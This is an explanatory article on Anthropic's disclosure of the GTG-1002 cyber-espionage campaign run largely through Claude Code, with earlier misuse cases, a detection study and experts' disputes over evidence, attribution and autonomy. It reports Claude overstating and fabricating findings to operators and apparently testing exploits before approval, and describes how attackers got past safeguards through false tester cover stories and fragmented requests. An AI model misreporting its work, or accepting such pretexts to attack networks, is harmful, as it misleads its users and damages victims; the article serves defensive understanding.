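# Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of an AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign

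## Misuse of Claude before the campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. In a longer report under the same title, Anthropic labelled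 the group GTG-1002. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's designation for actors it observes abusing AI.

Most people know Claude as a chatbot, which returns text that a person must then act on. Claude Code is an agent, meaning that the model runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again, with only occasional input from the user. Claude Code works in the terminal, where programmers type commands, so it can run programs as well as write them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, lets an agent use web browsers and databases or, if an attacker connects them, network scanners and password crackers. An intruder can therefore have an agent search a network instead of asking a chatbot how to do it.

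The public learns of such misuse mostly through threat intelligence reports, in which a company's security staff describe the abuse they found and what they did about it. An AI company can examine what users asked its model and how the model responded, but it usually cannot see the victims' machines. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it could not independently verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did outside its platform, and Anthropic noted in November that it could see only how Claude was used. Security firms commonly include indicators of compromise (IoCs) in their reports. These are technical traces of an attack, such as addresses and file signatures, that defenders can search for in their own systems. Without IoCs, outsiders have little means of checking a report's claims.

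Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, also rests on inference. A state-sponsored group works for a government or with its backing, and governments rarely admit to this. Investigators therefore rely on evidence such as infrastructure, language, working hours and choice of victims, and state how confident they are in the result. In October 2025 OpenAI described accounts whose language, time zones and themes all fitted what the security community knows of North Korean hackers, but it declined to attribute them. Anthropic made a much stronger commitment in November when it expressed "high confidence" in its attribution.

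### The reports of March and August 2025

Anthropic had published two collections of misuse cases earlier that year. The first, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), came out on 23 April, though its full title is dated March. The hacking it described was modest. One person used Claude to rewrite an open-source tool for gathering leaked passwords, to try to get into security cameras. A novice with little coding skill progressed from a simple script generator to a malware builder with a full graphical interface. The report also described scammers who posed as recruiters and had Claude rewrite their clumsy English to read like a native speaker's. In all three cases, Claude supplied code or text that a person then had to use. Anthropic could not confirm that any of these efforts had succeeded.

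An influence operation went further by having Claude decide whether each of its bot accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, based on the account's political persona. A commercial operator ran more than a hundred of these accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of the content went viral. Anthropic described this use as semi-autonomous, which seems fair, but the autonomy was narrow because Claude chose from a short list of actions in pursuit of the clients' objectives. OpenAI later linked the same operator to a network it had shut down in 2024, and cited the case as an example of how such actors switch between models.

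Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published on 27 August, described the use of Claude inside victims' networks. In its lead case, an extortionist tracked as GTG-2002 used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", the practice of programming by telling an AI what one wants. The full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" 17 organisations, while Anthropic's shorter post, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), says the criminal targeted them. Neither gives a count of confirmed break-ins.

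The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which the tool reads in every session. The file contained a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester working under support contracts, along with preferred attack methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weak points and sorted the results by country and technology. During live break-ins, it identified the most important servers, extracted sets of credentials, and gave guidance on lateral movement, or going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. It also produced disguised versions of a known hacking tool to get past Windows' built-in antivirus, and made new ones when the first attempts failed.

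The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents. The criminal threatened to publish it rather than encrypting the victims' systems as ransomware gangs do. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that included the victim's own figures and appeared on the victim's machines at start-up. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic mentioned occasional higher ones, and the deadlines were 48 to 72 hours. Claude also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in it.

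It is unclear how much of this the person decided, because Anthropic's own descriptions differ. In August the company credited Claude with both tactical and strategic decisions about how to get in, which data to take, and how to word the threats. It treated the criminal's instruction file as only a statement of preferences. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November Anthropic said that in the same case humans "remained very much in the loop", and added that the intruder had started from VPN connections that were already compromised.

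Both descriptions can be true if a person directs each step and an agent carries it out. The criminal did supply the aim, the cover story and the preferred methods. But Anthropic's emphasis shifted when it needed a baseline for calling the new campaign an escalation. The August account also gives no percentage for Claude's share of the work, so readers can't compare it with the 80 to 90 percent reported in November.

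Outsiders could not verify Anthropic's account from what it released. The session summaries and ransom notes in the August report are simulations that Anthropic staff wrote after studying the real material. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted that the company had published no technical indicators such as IP addresses or prompts. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, begun building a classifier (an automated screening tool) to detect such activity, and shared indicators privately with partners.

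Another case in the August report involved a UK-based ransomware seller, GTG-5004, active on dark-web forums since at least January 2025. Prices ranged from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software. Anthropic thought the seller could not write or debug the encryption without Claude. The case is decent evidence that a model can substitute for skill in making malware. Anthropic gave no number of buyers or victims, so it is hard to tell from this case how much damage followed.

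In the August case closest to the September 2025 campaign, an actor that resembled a Chinese state operation spent nine months attacking targets in Vietnam. The actor appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic found that the actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Claude served as an assistant to an operator who already knew Windows, Linux and web applications well. It wrote scanning tools, improved password attacks and analysed the results.

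### What had changed by the autumn

In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein described how attackers' use of AI progressed over the year. In March, they were copying and pasting from chatbot sessions to try to build malware or phishing lures. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to generate scripts and code more quickly. Klein called the September operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen", but stressed that people had built the software around Claude and reviewed its output.

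The stages overlapped more than this account suggests. The Vietnam operation used Claude as an assistant for nine months, and the vibe hacker, whose case Anthropic dates to June, was already using it for much more than generating scripts. An AI agent had therefore operated inside victims' networks before GTG-1002. The new element, according to Anthropic, was that a state-sponsored group had done this against many targets in parallel, with much less human direction.

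Other companies were reporting more limited uses of AI by attackers. In October OpenAI reported that the attackers it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods, and it found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. On 5 November Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware known to query a language model while running, including a program that the Russian state group APT28 had used against Ukraine. In that program, the model only wrote short commands for collecting documents and system information and did not find its own route through a network.

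On 3 October 2025, Anthropic argued in a post, *Building AI for cyber defenders*, that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity, meaning that models had become useful in practice to attackers and defenders. Much of its evidence came from tests of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions, the model solved 76.5 percent of the challenges given ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9 percent, and Anthropic called this a doubling in six months.

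CyberGym, a second benchmark, tests models on real open-source software. Given a rough description of a known flaw, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced it in 28.9 percent of cases under a limit of $2 per flaw. With thirty attempts, at a cost of about $45, it succeeded in 66.7 percent. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5 percent of the projects on a single attempt, compared with about 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and in more than a third of them over thirty attempts. Outside its own testing, Anthropic cited that summer's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which teams used language models to search millions of lines of code and found real flaws that nobody had planted. It also cited the vibe hacking and Vietnam cases.

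These results are evidence of fast improvement at finding flaws and solving contained puzzles. They are less direct evidence of whether a model can move through a company's defended network undetected, and Anthropic acknowledged that real-world security is more complicated than its evaluations capture. The Cybench scores also became outdated quickly. AI World reports that Anthropic later declared the benchmark saturated and that its Mythos model solved every task on the first attempt.

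Anthropic published the October post more than two weeks after it had detected the intrusions, and the only misuse cases the post describes are the two from August. The post could easily be mistaken for a forecast of the campaign, because Anthropic recalled when the campaign became public that it had "recently argued" that there was an inflection point. The August report is better evidence of foresight, since Anthropic wrote there that it expected operations like the vibe hacker's to become more common.

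### From detection to disclosure

The campaign's start date is not public. The best clue comes from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, in a statement to a House of Representatives hearing in December 2025. The statement was filed together with the *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025) from Google. Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, which places that activity in September or, at the earliest, the last days of August.

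- Mid-September 2025: Anthropic detects suspicious activity and opens an investigation.
- The following ten days: the company bans accounts as it identifies them, notifies affected organisations and coordinates with the authorities.
- 3 October: Anthropic publishes its "inflection point" argument without mentioning the campaign.
- 13 November: Anthropic discloses the campaign in a post and a full report.
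- 14 November: Anthropic corrects the post, which had put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second. The new wording is "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower.

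## How the attackers used Claude Code and how they were caught

The attackers ran the operation through an attack framework, software they had built around Claude Code. The framework gave small technical tasks to separate instances (running copies) of Claude, tracked progress and passed results from one session to the next. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human work. Once it was built, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

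The attackers wrote little malware. They relied on open-source tools that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for probing databases. Several MCP servers connected these tools to Claude. One let it run commands on dedicated testing machines, another let it control a web browser, and others analyzed code and checked suspected flaws. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study by Anthropic staff, adds that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing.

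None of the methods was fundamentally new, according to Graham's written statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Guru and colleagues counted 30 MITRE ATT&CK techniques in the campaign, compared with a median of 16 among the 832 banned accounts they studied. Dozens of actors they rated as medium risk used a similar number. Guru and colleagues still gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, mainly because the framework linked the techniques into a nearly continuous attack. That score reflects Anthropic's view of what matters, but the count shows that the group would not have stood out from a list of its techniques.

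It is less clear how much of the planning Claude did. One passage of the full report describes Claude as the orchestrator that broke attacks into tasks for subordinate instances, or "sub-agents". The next describes it as an "execution engine" in a larger system, with the system's logic controlling when the attack moved to the next phase. According to Anthropic's shorter post, the attackers split up the work. All three descriptions could be accurate if one instance of Claude planned the details within a sequence that people had programmed. That instance would have seen more of the attack than one that only scanned a server, so it would have had more chance to recognise what was going on.

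### The six phases

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. In the first, human operators chose the targets. An operator gave the framework a company or government agency, or its network, as a target, and the framework then set Claude to work on several targets in parallel.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude used the browser and scanning tools to list a target's systems, examine how users logged in and look for weaknesses. It kept separate records for each target and catalogued hundreds of services. In one network that the attackers entered, it also mapped the internal systems and identified the most valuable ones, including databases. Such mapping normally requires some access, so the phases probably overlapped. Claude then sent the operator a summary. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing until a person had reviewed the results.

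In the third phase, Claude confirmed possible weaknesses by researching each one, writing code to exploit it and testing the code. A human operator read Claude's findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in, which Claude then carried out. Permission to start exploitation is the first of three approval points named in Anthropic's report. In the report's worked example, however, Claude had confirmed that its code worked before the operator approved anything, which suggests it was already running tests against the target's systems without that permission.

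Once inside, Claude began the fourth phase by collecting passwords and authentication certificates from internal services and configuration files. It tested them on other systems to learn which services each one opened and with what privileges, and used the results to map the internal network and the routes through it. The second point at which people had to give approval was before Claude used stolen credentials for lateral movement, but the report is inconsistent about what they had to approve. The overview says that they authorised such use in general. The section on this phase says that they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which would have left Claude free to enter the others on its own.

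Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted their contents, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's second example, Claude used stolen credentials to log into a database and copy user account details. It then created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and wrote a summary. A person made the third kind of decision, the final choice of data to take, only after these steps.

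By then Claude had created the hidden account and downloaded the data to what the report calls a "local system". The report doesn't specify whether that system belonged to the attackers or was inside the victim's network. If it belonged to the attackers, they had already stolen the data and the operator was choosing what to keep. If it was inside the victim's network, the operator could still have stopped the theft by withholding approval.

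The sixth phase, documentation and handoff, needed no approval. Throughout the operation, Claude kept structured files recording the services it had found, the stolen credentials and data, the methods used and the progress of the attack. The files let the attackers resume work after an interruption and hand it from one operator to another. Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers passed lasting access to other teams after the initial intelligence gathering. In such cases, banning the Claude accounts would have stopped the automated work but left the intruders in the victim's network.

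The approvals could be very brief. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Klein's examples of what operators told Claude, including "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Klein and Graham both compared Claude's work to that of a team of about ten people.

Graham listed the need for approval among the campaign's "critical limitations" and told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models had requested it. But the attackers may also have wanted to approve these steps. A spy agency has good reason to decide when to break in and what to steal, since a careless move can expose the operation. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether the framework could have run without approval. In most of the later operations Anthropic described in September 2026, AI did the work directly or coordinated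 it, but people still set the targets and reviewed the theft of data.

### How the attackers got past the safeguards

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. The vibe hacker had used much the same cover story that summer. This lie is hard to guard against because authorised testers use the same tools to look for the same flaws, and Claude had no evident way to check whether a target had agreed to a test.

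Representative Seth Magaziner suggested to Graham in December that a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. That rule would also flag a great deal of ordinary security work. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now routes the riskier requests common to attackers and defenders through a verification programme, which lets defensive professionals continue their work.

The framework also kept the individual tasks small. System administrators routinely check whether a password works or list the services on a network, so an instance of Claude given only one such task had little sign that it was part of a break-in. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers then spread the tasks over many accounts, which worked on different parts of the attacks and different targets. They sent their traffic through a network that hid its origin. A safeguard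 that examined one request, or even one account, would therefore have covered only a fragment of the campaign.

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tested how much detection improves when a detector looks across sessions. The researchers used public reports to recreate 24 real campaigns, including GTG-1002, as sets of 4 to 16 fragments, each a separate request with no shared history. They kept an attack only if every fragment passed a safety check that examined one request at a time and the fragments together achieved the attacker's goal in an isolated test environment. They also generated harmless sessions on subjects such as system administration and IT support.

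They then trained seven detectors on records of what the AI did with its tools. Four of these used a graph that links actions that occur in the same session, involve the same file or address, or closely resemble each other. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most malicious actions and raises few false alarms. Across all the campaigns combined, the seven scored between 0.88 and 0.96, and the graph-based ones did best. The single-request check did little better than chance, but only because Mehta and colleagues had selected attacks that got past it. Its score is therefore less informative than the detectors' ability to find a pattern in those attacks.

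The scores for individual campaigns were lower. For GTG-1002, the best detector scored 0.81 and the worst 0.59, while for one campaign with very few fragments the best scored only 0.06. Mehta and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how many malicious actions each campaign contained. They compared each campaign with the whole set of harmless test sessions, so a few false alarms could outweigh the true detections in a small campaign. The problem would be worse for an AI company, because attacks make up a far smaller share of its traffic.

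There are other reasons to expect worse results in practice. An AI model wrote the harmless sessions, and the researchers acknowledge that these may differ from the malicious ones in ways they did not measure. The detectors also seem to have been trained on other versions of the campaigns they were tested on, which would make those campaigns easier to recognise than new ones. In *FragBench*, the attacker divides work between sessions, whereas GTG-1002 also divided it between accounts. The study is good evidence that checking requests one at a time misses some attacks and that linking requests can help catch them, but it doesn't show that such a detector would have caught GTG-1002 sooner.

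### Claude's errors

Claude often overstated its results to the operators. Anthropic found that Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude had, for example, reported access to an internal system it had not entered. Anthropic has not published a count of these errors, and its accounts differ on how frequent they were. The full report says that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", while the shorter post mentions only occasional errors.

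The operators therefore had to check the results Claude claimed, which Graham said took time and made the operation less effective. A false password would have been easier to catch, because it fails when tried, than a supposedly secret document that was already public, which a person would have to look for elsewhere or know the subject to recognise. Errors could also carry over into later work, since the framework used Claude's findings to decide what to ask for next. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They were also a practical reason for the human reviews between phases, which may also have had other purposes.

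### Detection and response

The operators' lie gained them time, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company had several automated systems watching for suspicious activity, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, a standard way to describe patterns found in malware. One of these systems, which Graham did not identify, raised an alert, and people began investigating immediately.

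The two weeks to detection start from the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, so they exclude any earlier use of Claude to prepare or test the framework. When Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham pointed to the attackers' efforts to hide what they were doing. Two weeks was a long time for a system that could make several requests per second, and the attackers got into some of their targets in that time.

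During the ten days of bans and notifications that followed, investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Because Anthropic banned the accounts one after another, some may have stayed active for part of that period. Anthropic also added detection for similar behaviour.

Anthropic shared indicators of compromise privately with partners. According to Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the partners included other leading AI developers that have threat-sharing agreements with Anthropic. Those developers could look for the same attackers among their own users. Klein told CyberScoop that the company did not want to share the indicators with the general public.

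Anthropic also improved its cyber classifiers and started work on early detection of autonomous attacks. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models had safeguards that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, in real time. Anthropic was still developing signals to detect an AI that carries out many steps of an attack on its own. Those signals address the GTG-1002 problem more directly, because the group had succeeded with requests that did not look prohibited.

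Most of the attempts on the roughly thirty targets failed. The Wall Street Journal reported that as many as four intrusions succeeded and that the attackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims. It said the attackers had not breached the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's statement explains why the other attempts failed, so it is unclear how much the victims' defences and Claude's own mistakes each contributed.

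## What outside researchers doubted and what came out later

Security researchers criticised the report as soon as it appeared. A few said it was made up. More complained that nobody could check it, that Anthropic had not explained why it blamed China, and that the company had exaggerated both Claude's independence and the importance of the campaign. Anthropic answered some of these complaints over the following year, mainly in Graham's congressional testimony and in its reports of June and September 2026.

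### Evidence

The full report contains no indicators of compromise (IoCs). Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that their absence "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out over that". He also expected existing detection methods to catch the open-source tools, in which case defenders had nothing new to do. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, Digitpatrox's repost of a BleepingComputer article.

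A security specialist who writes as djnn listed what a threat report normally provides, including domain names, file signatures, tool names and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic had described types of tools but named none. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, djnn also asked how an incident response team could recognise an AI agent in its own network. The question was fair, since Anthropic had presented the agent as the new part of the attack.

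The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report from the security firm Volexity, which included indicators of compromise and described hackers Volexity believed were linked to China. Volexity could see the attacks but had to infer that the hackers used a language model, partly from their nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see how its model was used but had to infer what happened in the attacks. A victim's account of the same intrusions would therefore be the best check on Anthropic's version, but the victims remain unnamed.

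Anthropic corrected the attack speed a day after its post appeared, which did not help its credibility. The mistake mattered because Anthropic had argued that the speed "proves" the attackers used an autonomous model rather than an interactive assistant. The corrected rate of several requests per second matches the full report and is still too fast for a person at a keyboard. A few copies of Claude working in parallel could reach that rate, but so could a simple script, so the speed is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of how much Claude decided for itself.

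In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought Anthropic's account was probably overstated but said that some details "ring true". He cited the splitting of tasks, the need to correct Claude's false findings and the small number of successful break-ins. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said that the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence, though he agreed that it dealt with a growing concern.

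Anthropic had shared indicators, but only privately, which helped only the partners who received them. Graham repeated the main claims under oath in December, which makes outright invention hard to believe but doesn't rule out exaggeration. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues supplied part of the missing ATT&CK mapping. They found techniques from 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics and named a few of those techniques, such as remote login over SSH.

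Anthropic improved its practice in its September 2026 report, which included indicators of compromise such as network addresses that attackers had used and identifiers for their Telegram groups. According to Martin (2026), *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, a news report for The Record, security experts largely applauded Anthropic's report. But it covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so its indicators belong to other operations and give outsiders no way to check the GTG-1002 case.

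### Attribution

Anthropic gave no grounds in November for its "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, pointed this out. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript of a press conference on 14 November, the spokesperson Lin Jian said he did not know the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking. China routinely denies accusations like this, so we can learn little from the denial, but Lin's complaint about the lack of evidence was accurate at the time.

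Graham explained the basis for the attribution a month later, in written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Anthropic had relied on technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their origin, on the choice of targets, and on the operators' habits. The operators kept to the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

The network could be the strongest evidence. If the attackers used servers or software that investigators had already tied to a Chinese state group, coincidence would be unlikely. Graham did not say whether they had, and nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can judge how strong the link is.

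Graham said the targets matched those the Chinese Communist Party was known to pursue. The published categories are too broad to show this, because many governments and criminals want to get into technology companies, banks and government agencies. The list of about thirty names might be much more distinctive.

A later case shows why a group's targets and location aren't enough to attribute it to a state. In September 2026 Anthropic described GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic called their work espionage and thought some of what was collected matched state priorities, but it did not attribute the group to the Chinese state.

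Working hours narrow the search to a time zone, which China shares with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. A regular lunch break suggests people doing a job rather than hobbyists, but it doesn't identify the employer, since a private contractor would probably keep the same hours as a government office.

Pauses in activity on public holidays could help distinguish operators in China from those in neighbouring countries, whose calendars differ, but the known dates of the campaign don't seem to include a Chinese public holiday. The official 2025 schedule in the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's Statutory Holidays Extended by Two Days* lists none between the end of the Dragon Boat Festival break on 2 June and the start of the National Day break on 1 October. The first confirmed offensive activity came at the end of August at the earliest, and Anthropic's ten days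 of account bans ended in late September. Because the accounts were already banned by October, their inactivity that month would not be evidence of a holiday break.

Graham may have been referring to earlier activity, such as months of building and testing the framework, or to other operations by the same group. He gave no dates, so the holiday evidence deserves little weight.

These are the usual kinds of evidence for an attribution, and their agreement makes a Chinese operation plausible. The further claim of state sponsorship depends heavily on the network evidence, which remains private.

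In a September 2026 report, Anthropic used softer wording, calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", and did not explain the change. This may not be a retreat, because it used the same phrase for other state-linked groups in that report. Anthropic found that one of them, the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006, was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Martin reported that Microsoft had investigated some of the same activity and linked it to part of Midnight Blizzard. The more telling difference is that Anthropic has cited no comparable outside investigation of GTG-1002.

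### Autonomy

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted that Claude had done 90 percent of the work. Mitrokotsa told Live Science that chaining the phases of a complex attack without human checks remains difficult, that Claude's errors pointed to "advanced automation" rather than true autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a middle position in The Star, saying that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI but that people still directed key elements.

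Part of the trouble is that Anthropic has applied the same 80 to 90 percent to different totals:

- The full report gives it as a share of "all tactical work", but then puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort".
- The Anthropic post gives it as a share of "the campaign".
- Graham's written testimony gives it as a share of "campaign tasks", with people reviewing Claude's output and directing it in the rest.
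- In his spoken testimony, Graham made it a share of the work that had previously required humans.

A share of the campaign should include choosing the targets and building the attack framework, which Klein had called the hardest part, while a share of tactical work excludes both. Graham's version doesn't clearly account for building the framework either, because he described the human tasks as review and direction. "Tactical work" is the easiest wording to defend, and "the campaign" is the strongest claim. Anthropic based its estimate on the tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it published no count or formula.

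The full report also gives times for Claude and the human operator in two worked examples. The last column is the operator's share of the combined time.

| Example | Claude | Human operator | Human share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |

The extremes pair the slowest operator with Claude's fastest run, or the reverse. In the first example, the human share is 14 percent if the operator spent ten minutes and Claude one hour, and less than 1 percent if the operator spent two minutes and Claude four hours. If longer jobs also needed longer reviews, the human share would be about 3 to 5 percent in both examples, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic estimated for the whole operation. People may have spent the remaining time on work outside the examples, such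 as choosing targets and checking Claude's false claims, or Anthropic may not have been measuring time.

Counting tasks gives different results. The first example lists five tasks for Claude and two actions for the operator, so Claude did 71 percent of them. But the report also divides Claude's five tasks into 14 smaller steps, and counting those raises its share of the same break-in to 88 percent. Any percentage of "tasks" depends on how finely the work is divided, and scanning a network can be divided into many small steps.

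Neither measure shows how much a decision matters. An operator who spent two minutes approving a break-in accounted for almost none of the time spent on the attack, but it was not supposed to proceed without that approval. An operator who typed "Yes, continue" after barely reading Claude's summary had formal control but exercised little of it. Mitrokotsa and Anthropic could therefore agree that people supervised the critical steps and still disagree about whether the attack was autonomous.

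Graham's preliminary comparison of Claude to a ten-person team managed by one human operator measures labour saved. Ten workers out of eleven is 91 percent, close to the other figure, but the estimate better shows what the attackers gained, which was that one person could run an operation that would otherwise need a team. The estimate apparently leaves out the people who built the framework, and Graham did not explain how Anthropic arrived at it.

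Mitrokotsa's comparison with existing scripts seems right for scanning and for testing passwords. It is less convincing for the steps where, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote code to exploit a particular flaw or judged which records in a stolen database had intelligence value. An ordinary script can't adapt to an unfamiliar system that way. Anthropic has not published the logs that would show how well Claude did this.

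### Significance

Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". He pointed out in The Stack that many organisations still have poor passwords and unpatched servers, and that attackers get in with simple scripts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using such studies to frighten people into regulation. On this view, using known tools to break into a few of about thirty targets was not much of a result for a state-backed group.

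Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed that the attacks were "trivial" but thought the critics had missed the point. AI had assisted people in earlier cases, but this time it largely ran the operation, with people assisting. Wilkes compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, which beginners write to check that a language works. If that is right, the modest results matter less than whether other attackers adopt and improve the method.

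Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to the ATT&CK framework, which produced 13,873 observations. They then gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

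Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The accounts were also not a random sample, so the percentages don't describe attackers in general. The actors' requests did change, however, with fewer to develop malware and other tools and more for work that normally takes place inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. The median number of techniques did not change.

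GTG-1002 scored 100 with only 30 techniques, which fits Wilkes's argument that the novelty lay in how the attackers combined them. But the score isn't independent support for that argument. Anthropic devised it for this study, after the campaign, and counts the model's contribution towards the total, so an attack that relied heavily on Claude was bound to rank high. A simpler count from the same data is more persuasive. Only 54 of the 832 actors used AI for lateral movement, so GTG-1002 was unusual among those Anthropic had caught.

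By September 2026, Anthropic was saying that the campaign's operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. It noted that public tools such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. An attacker can therefore download a version of that software, which had been the hardest part of the human operators' work.

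GTG-20006, a Russia-linked group, shows how far the method had developed. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and automated much of its work, from registering phishing domains to extracting stolen data. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind these workflows. Unlike GTG-1002, the group used custom malware. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it.

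GTG-20006 also had substantial results. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. Beaumont expected existing detections to suffice, which was reasonable for the open-source tools of 2025. That expectation is much less reasonable for malware that an agent rewrites whenever a detector catches it, though Anthropic said only that attackers could "in theory" outpace defenders this way.

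It is harder to say how widely the method has spread. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable and novel, and Martin observed that the company gave no broader figures on misuse. It is also unclear whether anyone copied GTG-1002. The vibe hacker had already used Claude Code inside victims' networks, and other groups could have arrived at the same method as the models improved.

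The models' limits have also changed. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude's errors remained "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

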